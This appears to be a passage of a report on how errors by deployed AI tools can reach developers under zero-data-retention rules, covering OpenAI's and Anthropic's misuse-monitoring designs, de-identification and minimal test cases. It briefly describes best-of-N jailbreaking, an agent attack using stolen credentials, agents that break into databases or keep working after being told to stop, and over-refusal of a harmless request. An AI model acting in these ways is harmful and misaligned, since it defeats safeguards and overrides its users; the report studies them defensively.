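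ZDR also restricts how a customer can investigate a failure. OpenAI's service for running evaluations isn't eligible for ZDR and stores data until the customer deletes it. A customer that reran a confidential failed case there would lose ZDR's protection for that case.

If a vendor or deployer buys the model through a cloud company, the developer may see nothing. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's Bedrock service normally retains all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review what classifiers flag, but AWS doesn't share the retained text with the model's developer. Amazon also offers Claude through a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data. Two hospitals that get Claude through Amazon may therefore have to ask different companies for a missing exchange.

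#### What customers send on purpose

Engineers can read conversations that users submit through feedback buttons and bug commands. When Anthropic was dealing with bugs in 2025, its privacy controls slowed its engineers down, but submitted feedback was exempt from them. Under the company's terms in late 2025, a thumbs-down in the Claude app or a bug report from Claude Code, its programming tool, sent Anthropic the whole conversation, which it could keep for up to five years. One click could therefore leave a client's file with Anthropic for far longer than ordinary logging would, so a bank or law firm has good reason to switch these features off. When a doctor clicks a thumbs-down in an AI scribe, the feedback normally goes to the scribe's vendor, and the model developer receives it only if the vendor passes it on.

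A support ticket also reaches a person and can explain what went wrong. OpenAI classes support requests as system data, which its terms define as containing no customer content. Its regional storage settings don't apply to system data, so a European hospital that pastes a patient's note into a ticket can't rely on those settings to keep the note in Europe.

Customers can also opt in to sharing their traffic for training. In 2025, OpenAI gave some API customers who did so a daily allowance of free use. Few hospitals, banks or law firms probably share traffic this way, because they can't accept such an offer when HIPAA or a client forbids the disclosure. The shared traffic also arrives without corrections, so the developer gets a large number of exchanges but little indication of which answers were wrong.

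### The 2026 dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Fable 5 and comparable models, even from customers with ZDR contracts. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company did this because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and software that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards.

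Regulated customers understood the argument but often couldn't accept the terms. Letting Anthropic hold their data meant notifying their own clients, rewriting contracts and meeting internal storage rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that they also objected to having Anthropic's staff as reviewers. Many of these firms work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, inside information or drug safety reports, and they already had their own trained and cleared staff.

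*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, also declined because it didn't want to expose its private test questions. Because of the rule, Anthropic lost an independent test that might have revealed weaknesses in its model. In an August risk report, the company acknowledged that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business if rivals didn't adopt a similar one.

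OpenAI took the opposite position. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, it promised to keep ZDR and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic planned to soften its rule, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world economy. Eligible customers received ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready. On Bedrock, this arrangement ends on 31 December 2026.

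### How Private Safety Processing works

PSP lets OpenAI's software look for patterns across many exchanges while the customer keeps the text. The consultancy Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*:

1. A classifier checks each exchange. If it refers one for further review, or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response.
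2. The system writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage, hosted by Amazon or Microsoft, and the customer must leave it there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
3. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't open the record.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together and raise an alert if they find a risk.
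5. The customer gets the full alert. OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

The customer then investigates using its own records. It can choose to send OpenAI relevant material to appeal or to explain a legitimate activity.

OpenAI has reserved two exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). It can withdraw ZDR for particular models and keep a customer's encrypted content on its own servers, with no human review unless the law requires it. It can also impose "Safety Retention" when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. It must notify the customer in writing in both cases. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement can still process protected health information under either exception, at least through the eligible parts of the API.

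OpenAI began rolling PSP out in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. The promised white paper has also appeared, and OpenAI's API terms now refer customers to one of its appendices.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS keeps the prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's access rules and audit logs. The customer can also hold the encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic, and when they find a suspicious pattern they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team to retrieve and investigate.

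*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic's announcement says the flags go directly to the customer. It doesn't describe a separate signal to Anthropic like the category and severity that OpenAI receives.

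Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta on 24 November. It works with Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is planned. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay for the storage.

In both systems, the developer's or cloud company's software still has to decrypt and read the text to scan it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that promising no employee can see the data is weaker than promising no system can. When that comparison appeared in early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

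The "customer" in these arrangements is whoever holds the account with the developer or cloud company. When a hospital buys an AI scribe, the account holder is usually the scribe's vendor. The vendor would then receive the stored exchanges and the alerts, and the hospital would need a contract that gives it access to them.

### Which failures the alerts cover

Both systems target serious misuse. EFS looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Stolen credentials are hard to spot because each request made with them can look ordinary. Pogorelec cites an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

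The systems also look for agents that exceed their authority, such as one that exploits a software flaw to enter an internal database, or one that keeps working after the user has told it to stop. These alerts are failure data that OpenAI could count by category and compare across model versions, but it wouldn't know what the agent had been doing unless the customer told it.

Neither company's published description includes alerts for ordinary errors, such as a wrong dose in a summary or a brief that relies on an overruled case. The table shows what happens if a hospital notices the dropped "denies" a week later and nobody has flagged or reported the exchange.

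| Arrangement | Where the exchange is | What the developer knows about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's default retention | On the developer's servers | Nothing |
| ZDR | Only in the hospital's or vendor's own records, if they kept it | Nothing |
| Bedrock with retention | On Amazon's servers | Nothing |
| PSP with ZDR | In the customer's storage if the sampling rule happened to select it | Nothing |
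| EFS with customer storage | In the customer's storage | Nothing |

EFS may be more useful than PSP to a hospital that wants to investigate, because it appears to store all the traffic it monitors, while PSP stores only exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that PSP detects abuse but doesn't give a business a forensic record, and that ZDR leaves investigation to the customer. A hospital or vendor that wants to report ordinary errors therefore has to keep its own logs.

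### Could the same design carry quality reports?

The design could also be useful for quality reports. Both companies look across many exchanges because a single one can seem innocent, and a fault that affects one note in fifty is also hard to recognize from a single note. If a system can find a pattern in stored text and send out only a label, a developer could, in principle, learn from that label that its model reverses negations.

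Detection would be the hardest part to add. A misuse classifier can often recognise dangerous content from the text alone, but detecting a wrong dose requires the correct dose for comparison. Storing the consultation transcript beside the note makes some errors visible, though AI reviewers do badly at noticing omissions. The most reliable evidence is the doctor's correction, which the developer's systems never receive. The vendor's product would have to save each correction with the original draft, where the monitoring software could compare them.

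The signal would also have to include at least the model version and the number of notes checked, not just a category and a severity. Even a short label can reveal too much. If a named bank automatically sent the label "transfer missing from suspicious activity report", it would disclose that it had drafted such a report. The bank would need to use a vaguer label, such as "omission in a financial summary", and perhaps delay sending it.

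Engineers would need a case they could rerun. OpenAI's appeal process already lets a customer choose what to send, and the company could let customers submit failed notes in a similar way. Someone at the hospital or vendor would still have to prepare each note before sending it, unless the contract let the developer see the whole note.

That contract would have to permit a new use of the data. The customers agreed to automated monitoring for misuse, and a hospital's lawyers would reasonably treat a search for clinical errors as a separate purpose. The ban on training classifiers would also keep a developer from using the errors it found to improve its error detector. The developer could train the detector on invented notes instead, or ask some customers for a narrow exception.

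Updating the monitoring software is also a problem, because a customer that has approved one version has to trust the next one too. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges for such systems. A quality monitor would probably need frequent updates, since new models make new kinds of mistakes.

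All of this seems technically feasible, and the customers who helped design EFS have shown that they can negotiate detailed terms when they want access to a model. They had a strong reason to negotiate, because they couldn't use Fable 5 without an agreement. Customers face no comparable pressure to submit quality reports, since a hospital can use a scribe for years without reporting a single error.

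Developers may soon see even less. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes the system as keeping prompts and responses encrypted inside isolated hardware while the model works on them, so that OpenAI can't read them even during processing. For customers who adopt it, the developer would have no copy of the exchange to look up after a complaint and would depend on whatever the customer chose to send.

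## Can a real case be de-identified and still show the failure?

A real case can often be de-identified and still show the failure, as long as the identifying details didn't contribute to it. A model that drops "denies" from "patient denies chest pain" will probably still drop it when the note has a different name and address. But the software that removes identifiers can miss some, and it can also delete or alter the detail that made the model fail. Settings that catch more identifiers usually remove more ordinary text too, so a hospital that lowers the risk of missing identifiers tends to raise the risk of losing that detail.

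### What the law counts as de-identified

HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification, which the US health department (HHS) explains in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). Under the first, *Safe Harbor*, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household members. They include names, phone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, dates more exact than a year, ages over 89 and voice prints. The last kind is any other unique number, characteristic or code.

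The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. A Mondaq summary of the guidance gives the example of a patient who is the former president of a state university. Having to remove voice prints is awkward when the vendor needs a recording to trace a misheard drug name.

Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge certifies that the risk of the expected recipient identifying the patient is very small. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) explains that how much the hospital has to remove depends on the context. Safe Harbor offers more legal certainty because the law lists what must be removed. Expert Determination suits failure reports better when an exact date is part of the failure, because an expert could let the date stay if the case goes only to a few engineers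 who have no other information about the patient.

European law sets a harder test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, proposed three criteria for anonymous data in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026):

- *No Record Isolation*: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- *No Linkage*: nobody can join a record to other information in a way that identifies the person. Merely probable matches count too, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out.
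- *No Inference*: nobody can use the data to deduce something specific and meaningful about an identifiable person.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. "Patient denies chest pain" would meet them, but the record of a full medical consultation will almost always fail the first, because the more details a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. That record can still count as anonymous if the hospital shows that nobody is reasonably likely to single out the patient from it. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026).

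#### Anonymous to whom?

Under the *EDPS v SRB* ruling, whether a case counts as de-identified can depend on whether the hospital or the developer holds it. The dispute began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent some of them, in coded form, to the auditing firm Deloitte.

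The press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that the Board had a duty to tell people who might receive their comments, even if the comments were not personal data for Deloitte. That duty arose when the Board collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them. By the same reasoning, a hospital that plans to send coded notes to a developer should mention such recipients in its privacy notice, even if the developer could never identify a patient.

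Under its draft guidelines, the EDPB would judge a note from the hospital's perspective if a developer examines it on the hospital's behalf, so the note remains personal data in the developer's hands. Only a developer that decides for itself how to use the note can rely on its own inability to identify the patient. A contractual promise not to re-identify anyone helps, but the EDPB would count it only as a supplement to technical measures. The EDPB also advises against calling data "de-identified" if people remain identifiable.

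### How software removes identifiers

De-identification software finds the identifiers and then hides them. The oldest tools use rules and dictionaries. A rule might treat any eight digits after "MRN" as a medical record number, and a dictionary lists common surnames and towns. Trained models learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers, so they can recognise a surname that isn't in any dictionary. A general-purpose language model needs only instructions and perhaps some examples. Many hospitals can't send notes to an outside service, so they need a model that runs on their own machines.

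The software can mask each identifier it finds, turning "Maria Lopez" into "[NAME]", or replace it with a realistic substitute. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) replaced the identifiers in 1,381 notes from Stanford. Each name became another plausible name. The software moved all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so the intervals between events stayed the same. New record numbers had the same length and format as the originals.

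Replacing identifying details with realistic false ones keeps the text reading like a normal note, so the model is more likely to treat it like one. If the software misses a real name, a reader may not be able to tell it from the false names around it. The replacements have to match across the whole case, though. If the patient is Anna in the transcript and Claire in the draft note, the developer will see an error that the model never made.

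### How many identifiers do the tools miss?

Researchers report a tool's *recall*, the share of real identifiers that it finds, and its *precision*, the share of its findings that really are identifiers. A tool with low precision removes a lot of ordinary text.

Both depend heavily on where the notes come from. *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023) tested six tools on six collections of notes. On nursing notes from a Boston hospital, a model trained on other medical records found 39% of the names, while two tools that use rules and dictionaries each found 97%. The developers of those two tools had built them on notes from the same hospital, so the result doesn't show that dictionaries are better in general. A third dictionary tool found 68%. On radiology reports from a children's hospital in Toronto, none of the six tools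 found more than 57% of the names.

Newer tools do better. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined rules with Gemma 4, an open model from Google small enough to run on one graphics card. One version added a trained clinical model and removed everything any detector flagged, which favoured recall. Another left out the clinical model and favoured precision. Burkin compared these versions with existing tools on the Boston nursing notes and on discharge summaries from the same hospital.

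| Tool | Nursing notes: recall / precision | Discharge summaries: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Burkin's version favouring recall | 99% / 54% | 95% / 96% |
| Burkin's version favouring precision | 97% / 83% | 94% / 99% |
| deid, a rule-based tool built on these nursing notes | 97% / 73% | 92% / 96% |
| Stanford/Penn, a trained model | 96% / 64% | 74% / 98% |
| Philter, rules and dictionaries | 91% / 7% | 99% / 72% |

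The hospital had removed identifiers from the discharge summaries, and Burkin filled the blanks with invented ones. The Stanford/Penn model's low recall on these summaries comes almost entirely from names that Burkin put into blanks of unclear type. The model found 41% of those but over 99% of the rest, so it might do much better on real summaries. Burkin also had the language model check its own findings, but it discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers.

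#### Identifiers that only the hospital knows

Some identifiers are hard for an outsider to recognize. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested eight language models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which trained staff had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best overall and found 96%. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were specific to the institution, such as the abbreviation "TCH" or the name of a hospital building. When the researchers listed these categories in the prompt, the model found 48 of the 61.

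The staff had also missed some identifiers. The models removed 414 items that nobody had marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them found that all 49 were real identifiers. The researchers then re-marked the ten notes with the most disagreement and added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Those notes were the worst cases, but they show why a published recall figure can be misleading. If the reference labels omit the name of a building, missing that name doesn't lower a tool's recall score, while removing it counts as an error and lowers its precision score.

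Place names are a more general weakness. None of the four language models that Posada and colleagues tested found more than 66% of the locations in the Stanford notes. A hospital therefore can't choose a tool from published scores alone. It also has to test the tool on its own notes and have someone who knows the local names check the output.

#### From missed identifiers to leaking notes

A small miss rate adds up because one note can hold many identifiers. Suppose a note holds 20, and a tool catches each one independently with 99% probability. It catches all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of such notes still contain at least one identifier. At 99.9% per identifier, that share falls to about 2%.

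The number of identifiers in a document matters as much as the miss rate. Burkin's discharge summaries held about 59 each, so under the same assumption even 99% recall would leave at least one identifier in roughly 45% of them. The version favouring recall missed 10 identifiers in the nursing notes, which held fewer than one each on average, so at most 10 of the 1,307 notes were affected. It missed 1,371 in the 494 discharge summaries, nearly three per summary.

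In practice, misses aren't independent. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time, so the misses cluster in fewer notes than the formula predicts. Many leaks are also harmless, since a stray date identifies far fewer people than a full name. But a hospital that sends many cases has to consider the risk across the whole batch. If each note has a 2% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak in 50 notes is about 64%.

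A failure report can be de-identified more carefully than a research dataset, because a hospital may send only a few notes instead of a hundred thousand. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) found that a large language model, Llama-70B, needed about two minutes per note, which is far too slow for a hospital's whole archive. They cite an older study in which people took about a minute and a half per note. For a report of five notes, the hospital can easily run the slow model and have a person read the result.

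### Could someone still recognise the patient?

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Safe Harbor, which removes a list of identifiers from patient records, is out of date because language models can infer the missing details from what remains. For example, a note that mentions a pregnancy and a love of dressage suggests a woman who lives in a wealthy area.

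They tested this on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. After de-identifying the notes with Philter, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to guess six facts about each patient or note: sex, neighbourhood, the area's income level, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. They then searched the hospital's database for every patient who matched the guesses and picked one at random. The best version of this attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about once in 300 attempts. Always guessing the most common answers found the right patient at most 0.0091% of the time.

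The attack required a database of all the hospital's patients and a large set of its notes to train on. A developer that receives a failed note should have neither. Some of the clues may also have been ordinary identifiers that Philter missed, in which case better cleaning would have helped. But Jiang and colleagues used a small model and chose at random among the matches, and they expect that an AI agent able to search the web would do better. So 0.34% is not a good estimate of the risk for a note sent to one developer, which could be higher or lower. The attack does show that a note can comply with Safe Harbor's list and still contain clues to who the patient is.

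News coverage may be a more realistic danger for a single case. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State that contained no names or addresses. The researchers used news reports about 81 named patients and matched 35 of the patients to a single record each. If a failed note is about a child who fell from a ski lift, anyone who remembers the news story can work out whose note it is, even if the software removed the name.

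The risk also depends on what the developer does with the note. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 clinical notes without removing the identifiers. When they gave it a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, 96% of its outputs repeated text from the training notes. With only public facts such as age and occupation, it repeated very little. De-identified notes should be much safer to train on, but a name the software missed could do more harm in training data than in a test file that a few engineers can open. A hospital can reduce this risk by letting the developer test on its cases but not train on them.

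### When redaction removes the failure

None of these tests checked whether a model that had failed on the original note still failed on the cleaned one. The closest evidence concerns clinical facts lost during de-identification. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) ran several de-identification tools on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists. The language model Llama 3.3 wrongly removed 1.6% of the ordinary words, while ClinicalBERT, a smaller model trained on clinical text, removed 19%. On 2,000 discharge summaries from a hospital whose notes had been part of ClinicalBERT's training, Llama wrongly removed 1.7% and ClinicalBERT 0.6%.

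Palacios and colleagues found that a general-purpose name detector mistook the names of drugs, diagnoses and body parts for identifiers. If an AI scribe recorded the wrong drug and de-identification software then masks the drug's name, the report no longer shows the error.

Language models can also change words instead of removing them, especially when the prompt tells them to write out the whole note again. The standard scores don't measure this well. One automatic measure compares the diagnosis codes predicted from a note before and after de-identification, but it performed poorly when Aghakasiri and colleagues had clinicians check it. For instance, a change to the patient's medical history or job usually leaves the codes the same.

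Zambare and colleagues used a newer measure, in which a language model looks for sentences whose clinical meaning has changed. Most tools scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1. At 0.99, about one sentence in a 100-sentence note would be changed. A researcher with thousands of notes can tolerate that, but a failure report may depend on a single sentence. Burkin's design avoids most rewriting, because the language model only lists the identifiers and ordinary software replaces them in the original text.

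#### Identifiers that cause the failure

Even perfect de-identification can remove the failure if an identifier helped cause it. Suppose a model reads that a patient took antibiotics from 26 February to 5 March and gets the number of days wrong. Masking both dates leaves nothing to calculate. Moving them 40 days later keeps the interval but puts both dates in April, which could remove the error if the model made it because February is short.

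A failure can also depend on a name. A model might mistake the surname Parkinson for a diagnosis, or confuse a patient's daughter with the patient's nurse because both are called Maria. If software changes Parkinson to Miller, or gives the two women different names, the failure disappears. If a model makes more mistakes with Bengali names than with English ones, a Bengali name has to be replaced with another Bengali name. The library that Zambare and colleagues used to generate replacements produces American details by default.

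Safe Harbor doesn't list diagnoses, so the hospital can usually leave a rare one in, unless it knows that the diagnosis would identify the patient. Replacing it with a common disease may hide the failure, since training data probably contains far more about common diseases. When only one patient in the region has the condition, the hospital may have to choose between protecting the patient and showing the failure.

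Long records combine these difficulties. If the model fails only when given 50 pages of history, the hospital has to de-identify all 50, and each page adds identifiers that the software could miss. Masking also changes the text in hundreds of places, any of which could affect the result.

#### Rerunning the cleaned case

The hospital or vendor can check whether the de-identified copy still shows the failure by running it and the original several times on the same version of the product. Suppose the original fails in 30% of runs. If de-identification had made no difference, the chance of 20 runs in a row without a failure would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%, so 20 successes would be strong evidence that the copy no longer shows the failure.

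If the model no longer fails on the de-identified case, the hospital has learned something about the cause. It can restore the real dates, then the real names, and so on, until the model fails again. If restoring the surname brings the failure back, the report can explain that the model mistakes surnames for diseases, and the hospital can demonstrate this with an invented patient called Parkinson. The developer may find this more useful than the original note.

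The comparison also catches errors that cleaning introduced. A model may fail on "[NAME] saw [NAME] on [DATE]" even though it handled the original correctly, and an engineer who received only the masked copy could spend days on a fault that no customer encounters.

### Why legal and financial files are harder

Many of the identifying details in a clinical note, such as the name and date of birth, are separate from the medical facts, but the facts of a legal dispute can identify the client by themselves. To show how details can combine to identify someone, the EDPB describes a busy street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both.

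Suppose an AI tool misreads a contract in which a large ferry operator buys a family-owned rival, at a price that depends on the renewal of a harbour licence. Even with the names removed, people in the ferry business would recognise both companies. The law firm could change the ferries to buses, but different licensing rules would then apply, and the model might read the contract correctly. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers the file, although much of it may fall outside the GDPR, which protects people and not companies as such.

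Legal files are also easier to link to other information. An attacker normally needs medical records that are not public to match a clinical note to a patient. Many court filings are public, and a distinctive sentence from a draft brief may appear word for word in the version the firm later files. Deals attract press coverage. If a developer wanted to publish the case in a test set, the firm would have to consider everyone who might read it. The EU's Court of Justice took that approach in *OC v Commission*, where it considered what investigative journalists could work out from a press release when deciding whether the release contained personal data.

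Waiting to report a failure helps in some cases. Before companies announce a merger, its existence may be inside information, and even an anonymous description could reveal it. After the announcement, the merger is public, but each side's negotiating position and its lawyers' advice stay confidential.

Banks face a similar problem with numbers. To disguise an account history, a bank can shift every date by the same amount and multiply every payment by the same factor, which preserves the general pattern. But US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who repeatedly deposits $9,500 may be trying to stay below that limit. Doubling the amounts would put the deposits well above the limit and remove the reason for suspicion, while leaving them unchanged may let someone identify the customer from the exact sequence of payments.

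A law firm has the best chance of showing a failure without identifying the client when the failure depends on a small part of the file. A standard indemnity clause, under which one party agrees to cover the other's losses, appears in thousands of contracts. If the model misreads the clause even when given nothing else, the firm can send the clause alone. But if the model misreads it only in combination with the price formula and the harbour licence, removing the names won't make the contract safe to send.

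## Can an invented case replace the real one?

An invented case can replace the real one if it makes the model fail in the same way. For many errors, someone can build one by cutting the real case down, replacing what is left with made-up details, and checking at each step that the model still fails. The resulting minimal test case describes no real patient or client, so it avoids most of the difficulties of de-identification. The method works poorly when a failure depends on a long document, or when nobody can tell what caused it.

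### Cutting a failing case down

Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe *delta debugging*, an algorithm that cuts a failing input down automatically. It splits the input in two and runs each half. If one half still fails, the algorithm discards the other and repeats. If neither half fails alone, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, then tries each piece by itself and the whole input without that piece. It stops when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. In one test, printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser. The algorithm cut the page to one line in 57 runs.

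Delta debugging also works on language models, because it needs only their inputs and outputs. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to find out why models refuse harmless requests. For example, it traced the refusal of "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to the word "kill".

Suppose a hospital's scribe fails on a transcript of 160 sentences. Near the end, the doctor sums up aloud: "Mr Okafor denies chest pain. He's had palpitations since he moved to nights at the paper mill." The draft note lists chest pain and palpitations. The hospital or its vendor could proceed as follows:

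1. Run the last 80 sentences alone. The draft still lists chest pain, so the first 80 can go.
2. Keep cutting until only the doctor's two sentences remain. The scribe handles the first one correctly by itself, so the failure needs both.
3. Cut words. The night shifts and the paper mill turn out to be irrelevant.
4. Replace what is left. "Mr Okafor" becomes "Patient", and the scribe still fails. Changing the palpitations to a rash makes the error disappear, but changing them to breathlessness brings it back.

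The hospital ends up with "Patient denies chest pain. Reports breathlessness." It has also learned that the scribe may drop a denial when the next symptom suggests heart trouble. If the vendor sends the two sentences straight to the model and asks only for a summary, and the denial is still missing, the fault is probably in the model and the developer should hear about it.

A crash is a failure whatever the algorithm has deleted, but deleting words from a consultation can change the right answer. If the algorithm cuts "denies" from "denies chest pain", a draft that lists chest pain is correct. The check for failure therefore has to confirm that the shortened input still contains the denial and that the draft leaves it out.

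A shortened case can also fail for a different reason from the original. *SEDCoT* (2026), a system for translating old COBOL programs, warns of this problem with checks that only distinguish pass from fail. The hospital can test for it by changing only the palpitations to a rash in the full transcript. If the error disappears there too, the two sentences probably capture the original cause.

### When the model fails only sometimes

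Delta debugging assumes that one run is enough to tell whether a shortened input still fails. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) explains why this assumption fails in systems that behave partly at random. As when testing a fix, one clean run is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If the scribe originally failed in 30% of runs, the hospital needs 13 clean runs to be 99% confident that a cut has removed the fault. For the same confidence, *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives 44 clean runs at a 10% failure rate and 458 at 1%.

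A single failure, by contrast, proves that the shortened version can still fail, so the hospital can stop running it. The table gives the estimated total for 40 shortened versions, assuming half still fail at the original rate and the rest never fail.

| Share of runs that fail | Clean runs before deciding the fault has gone | Total runs for 40 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 40 |
| 30% | 13 | About 330 |
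| 10% | 44 | About 1,100 |
| 1% | 458 | About 11,100 |

Stopping too early affects privacy as well as accuracy. After an unlucky series of clean runs, the algorithm keeps text it could have deleted, and that text may be the patient's own words.

Valle and colleagues reduced the work by accepting promising cuts provisionally, checking them thoroughly later, and returning to an earlier version if a cut proved wrong. They tested lift-control software, a mobile robot and a robot arm controlled by an AI model. The shortened inputs often triggered the failure more reliably than the originals, because the cuts had removed other sources of randomness. If the same is true of a scribe, the later steps will need fewer runs, and so will the developer's test of a fix.

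### Crash reports that leave out the document

Software companies faced a similar problem with crash reports, because the document that crashes a word processor may be confidential. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes the first ten years of Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft started in 1999. Most reports contain only a label for the probable bug, and the system counts the reports with each label. If engineers need more, the system can collect part of the computer's memory, with the user's consent. That memory may hold personal information that the system can't reliably find and remove, so Microsoft collects as little of it as possible.

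Bugs that the system reported were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to be fixed than bugs that people reported. The automatic reports recorded what was happening inside the program, while people described symptoms, as a hospital does when it tells a developer "the note was wrong."

*Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy* (Castro, Costa and Martin, 2008) describes a way to send a working example of a crash without the user's document. Their tool replays the crash and records the conditions the program checked, such as whether the first character was a G. Software called a solver then computes a new input that meets all of these conditions. The program follows the same path with this input and crashes at the same point.

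One example is a web server that crashes when a web address is too long. The real address contained a customer's name, a purchase and a credit card number, and the standard Windows report included all three. The invented input that replaced it was the command "GET", a space and 21 empty characters.

The tool also estimates how much a report reveals. If a fraction α of all possible inputs of the same length would meet the conditions, the report reveals −log₂ α bits about the original. The web request revealed about 32 bits, nearly all for "GET" and the space. In another test, a confidential document crashed Microsoft Word. A recovery tool extracted 28,295 words from the original and three, all formatting terms, from the replacement.

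This method doesn't work for language models. An ordinary program takes different paths for different inputs, but a language model puts every prompt through much the same sequence of calculations. An invented prompt that only had to follow the same path could therefore be almost any text of the same length, including text the model handles correctly. Requiring the same intermediate values as well would rule out everything except the original text, because different prompts produce different values. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) and reconstructed exact prompts from those values.

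The 2008 solver also couldn't handle floating-point arithmetic, the approximate decimal arithmetic that language models run on. Wherever this arithmetic came up, the tool copied the original characters into the report. Newer solvers can handle some of it, but a large model performs billions of these calculations for each word. Delta debugging avoids the problem because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs and doesn't analyze the calculations between them.

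#### A failure report with no text at all

Engineers who can see inside the system sometimes don't need a prompt to reproduce a fault. One fault behind Claude's worse answers in 2025 was in an operation that quickly picks out the most probable next words. On Google's TPU chips, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Anthropic gave Google's compiler engineers code to reproduce the fault. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so the engineers had a right answer to compare against.

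Here Anthropic was the customer and Google was the supplier. A hospital couldn't have written that report, because it would have seen only the bad answers. Even Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, one of the models that may have been affected, but it reversed the change there as a precaution.

### Synthetic text from many failures

A vendor that has collected hundreds of failed notes could generate invented notes that resemble the whole collection, instead of reducing each one by hand. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019) proposed using generated examples for debugging when engineers are not allowed to look at users' data. The generator can use differential privacy to protect the people in the original notes by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon gives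 stronger privacy.

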